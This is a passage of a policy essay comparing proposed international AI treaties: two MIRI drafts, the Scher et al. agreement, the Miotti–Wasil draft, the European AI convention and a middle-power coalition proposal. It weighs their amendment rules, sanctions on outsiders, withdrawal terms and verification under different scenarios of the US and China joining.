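Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles and open its chip factories to inspection without formally joining. Those factories matter to any AI agreement, but Taiwan's status makes formal membership difficult. Taiwan already does something similar with the NPT. It is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

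MIRI's two versions divide power differently. In the website version, each party has one vote in an annual conference, and a council of 15 makes most operational decisions by majority. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have designated seats on this council but no veto, and the parties elect the other ten members. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council has control and initially consists of only the United States and China. Either country can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body, and together they can amend the text for every other party.

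Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that an agreement would be easier to update if few governments had to approve each change. Updating quickly matters because, by estimates they cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have needed nine times as many two years earlier.

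The Miotti–Wasil draft is weakest on how to change its limits. Its parties must review the limits at least once a year in Geneva, but it has no voting rule for changing them. An international agency would eventually adjust the limits, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. In the meantime, the same limit would allow increasingly capable models.

Amending the European convention, by contrast, requires approval from the Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. As a party, Japan could block an amendment, but it would have no vote in the committee. This procedure is tolerable for general principles on human rights, which do not need yearly revision, but it would be far too slow for a limit on AI training.

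### Pressure on outsiders and the cost of leaving

Article 25 of the European convention encourages parties to help states that have not joined follow the convention, and to include them in exchanges of information. The convention does not require parties to restrict trade with those states. The Miotti–Wasil draft requires parties to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can veto any binding action there.

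MIRI's website version sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the treaty. Only parties could own large groups of AI chips. Both MIRI versions also provide for sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, which is plausible when the two largest AI powers lead it but much less plausible for a coalition without either.

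The middle-power proposal therefore needs another source of pressure. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. If an outside state kept crossing them, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would act together so that any retaliation fell on the whole coalition rather than on the first member to act.

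The proposal argues for taking such a risk because middle powers are already in danger. They cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop it alone. Their remaining option is a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will still respect its sovereignty. Even that depends on the superpower keeping its AI systems under control.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* predicts that the coalition would then grow faster, because each new member would make trade inside it more valuable and exclusion more damaging. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would face isolation from the rest of the world. This is the tipping effect from the economic models, but the penalty for staying out would be much larger than any environmental treaty has imposed.

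Critics reply that Washington could press the coalition's members one at a time, with tariffs for some and security guarantees for others, and make leaving early attractive. One author accepted the point and admitted the first version had not addressed it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected, but thought the agreement ultimately depended on conviction. A government that expected to lose its independence even if American superintelligence turned out well would be hard to tempt away.

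Penalties for defectors could backfire. A cautious government would see that Washington might punish it for staying in the treaty and that its partners might punish it for leaving, so the safest response would be never to ratify. The argument that conviction would keep governments in is stronger, but few seem to have that conviction yet, and Canada's quick retreat over its digital services tax is not encouraging. A government that feared for its independence might hold out longer, though the coalition would need enough such governments to meet its 20 percent threshold.

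Timing is the other weakness. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was only a few years away, they might accept almost any economic loss for a chance of winning. The proposal acknowledges this and says that economic pressure works best early, before AI has automated much of its own research. In the most extreme cases, both the proposal and MIRI's drafts would allow members to use force to stop any state from developing superintelligence, whether or not it had joined.

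The rules on leaving also affect who will join. A party can leave the European convention on about three months' notice without giving a reason. Miotti and Wasil would require six months' notice and the same kind of explanation that the NPT requires. MIRI's *Summary* describes "orderly withdrawal", but a departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment before it left.

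For Kenya this would be a small sacrifice. The United States would have to dismantle most of the world's AI computing power, so American senators would have good reason to regard joining as irreversible. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be hard because one departure could restart the AI race. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. But North Korea left the NPT despite the prospect of sanctions, and a superpower that had decided to race would probably keep its chips despite that prospect too.

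### If both superpowers stay out

Suppose thirty middle powers ratified each text in turn, while the United States and China refused. The European convention would work normally. Its parties would meet, exchange information and, within two years of joining, report on what they had done. None of this depends on the United States or China, but very little of it affects how American and Chinese companies train frontier models.

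The Miotti–Wasil treaty would also be in force, and its restrictions would apply in full to the thirty members. Their companies could not train or use large models, while American and Chinese companies could go on building them. The draft gives members no shared way to put pressure on non-members and has no transition period for people who already depend on the banned systems.

The agreement by Scher and colleagues could hardly operate without the United States and China. Its governing council, which appoints the head of the technical body and sets and funds the budget, would be empty. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations also needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the lower figure in about a week. Without those inspectors, a university in Toronto would need an exemption to train even a modest model, and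 no council would supervise the officials who grant exemptions.

The website version would work better without the United States and China. Its council needs ten members for a quorum, so the ten elected members could make decisions if all of them attended. Britain and France could fill two more seats. However, the Netherlands and South Korea would be very unlikely to join, because they would have to refuse by default to sell chipmaking machines and AI memory chips to the United States, which protects them militarily.

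The middle-power proposal is the only draft written for a treaty that the United States and China at first reject. It can enter into force without either of them, and its penalties give members a way to respond to countries that stay out. But it also calls for members to start a trade conflict over services that their own banks and hospitals use, and their risk is greatest when the two superpowers are outside the treaty.

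### If one superpower applies to join

The European convention's rules affect the United States and China differently. The United States is still a signatory, so it could ratify at any time without anyone's permission. It could use the only reservation the text allows, which binds the federal government but requires it only to encourage the states to act. It could also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

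China would have to wait until the convention was in force and then obtain an invitation. Any existing party could block the invitation, even if China accepted every article. China would also know before applying that the Committee of Ministers can end its cooperation with an outside state over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. Such conditions are easier to justify in a convention on human rights and democracy than in a treaty on dangerous models.

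Under the Miotti–Wasil draft, the United States and China could join without an invitation, but the terms would be severe. Thirty days after depositing its consent, the United States would have to ban its own companies' leading models, including those its armed forces use. China could continue with its own models, because nothing in the text makes one country's duties depend on the other's. The linked clause described for late accession would prevent the United States from being bound alone, but it would not make the ban less severe.

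MIRI's timetable also works badly for a state that joins late. Suppose the treaty entered into force on 30 May 2029 and China joined in 2031. The 120 days for moving chips into declared facilities run from the treaty's entry into force, so they would have ended on 27 September 2029. Read literally, the clause would put China in breach on the day it joined. Negotiators could fix this by counting the 120 days from the date each state becomes bound.

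The division of power is harder to correct. In the version by Scher and colleagues, if China joined without the United States and took its seat, it would be the only member of the council and could set the budget and amend the agreement without the consent of the thirty states that started it. China still could not get a medium-sized training run approved, because that also requires an American inspector. The website version would give China one of 15 votes on the council. China could not stop the council from tightening a limit on training, but like every other party it could block an amendment to the treaty itself.

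The middle-power proposal would put far more pressure on China than on the United States, although it treats joining as a way for either superpower to undermine the other. If the United States joined, the members could hold up to 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, and China would face an almost complete coalition. If only China joined, the United States would still have more than 70 percent. The members could threaten the United States' chip supply and foreign sales, but American leaders might conclude that their lead was large enough to finish the AI race first.

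### If both superpowers apply

The order of joining would matter most under the European convention. If the United States ratified before the parties voted on inviting China, it could keep China out by refusing consent. The parties could prevent this by inviting China first, but the convention does not require them to. Even if both countries joined, they could keep their military AI and most of their unreleased research outside the rules.

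The Miotti–Wasil treaty would let the United States and China join on the same day if they coordinated the deposit of their ratifications. They would then have the same limit and a direct line for emergencies, but no agency would check whether either was complying. Each would declare its own large groups of chips and promise to negotiate about outside inspections. Either could leave after six months' notice, and the other would remain bound until it had given notice and waited six months itself. Two governments that distrust each other would probably want the inspections settled before they ratified.

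Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement for this case, and it is by far the most detailed on how the United States and China would check each other. Both countries would run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body learned. American inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in China, and Chinese inspectors would have to approve those in the United States.

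They also describe a possible route to it in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems and announce major training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after the two had tested ways to verify them. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 resemble the early stages, though neither government has committed to the later ones.

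Under this arrangement, other countries would have almost no control. Canada could recommend an amendment but could not vote on it, and the two council members could relax the limits whenever both wanted to. Under the website version, by contrast, eight votes on a full council could tighten a training limit even if the United States and China both objected. That would appeal to middle powers but would probably be unacceptable to the United States and China, whose companies the limit would mainly affect.

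If both superpowers joined the middle-power coalition, its trade penalties would have achieved their purpose, and the members would need a way to verify the limits. The proposal leaves verification to a separate framework and suggests Articles IV to IX of MIRI's latest text. In the version by Scher and colleagues, those articles give American and Chinese inspectors key approval powers. The middle powers would have to renegotiate control of the treaty just as they lost their main means of pressure.
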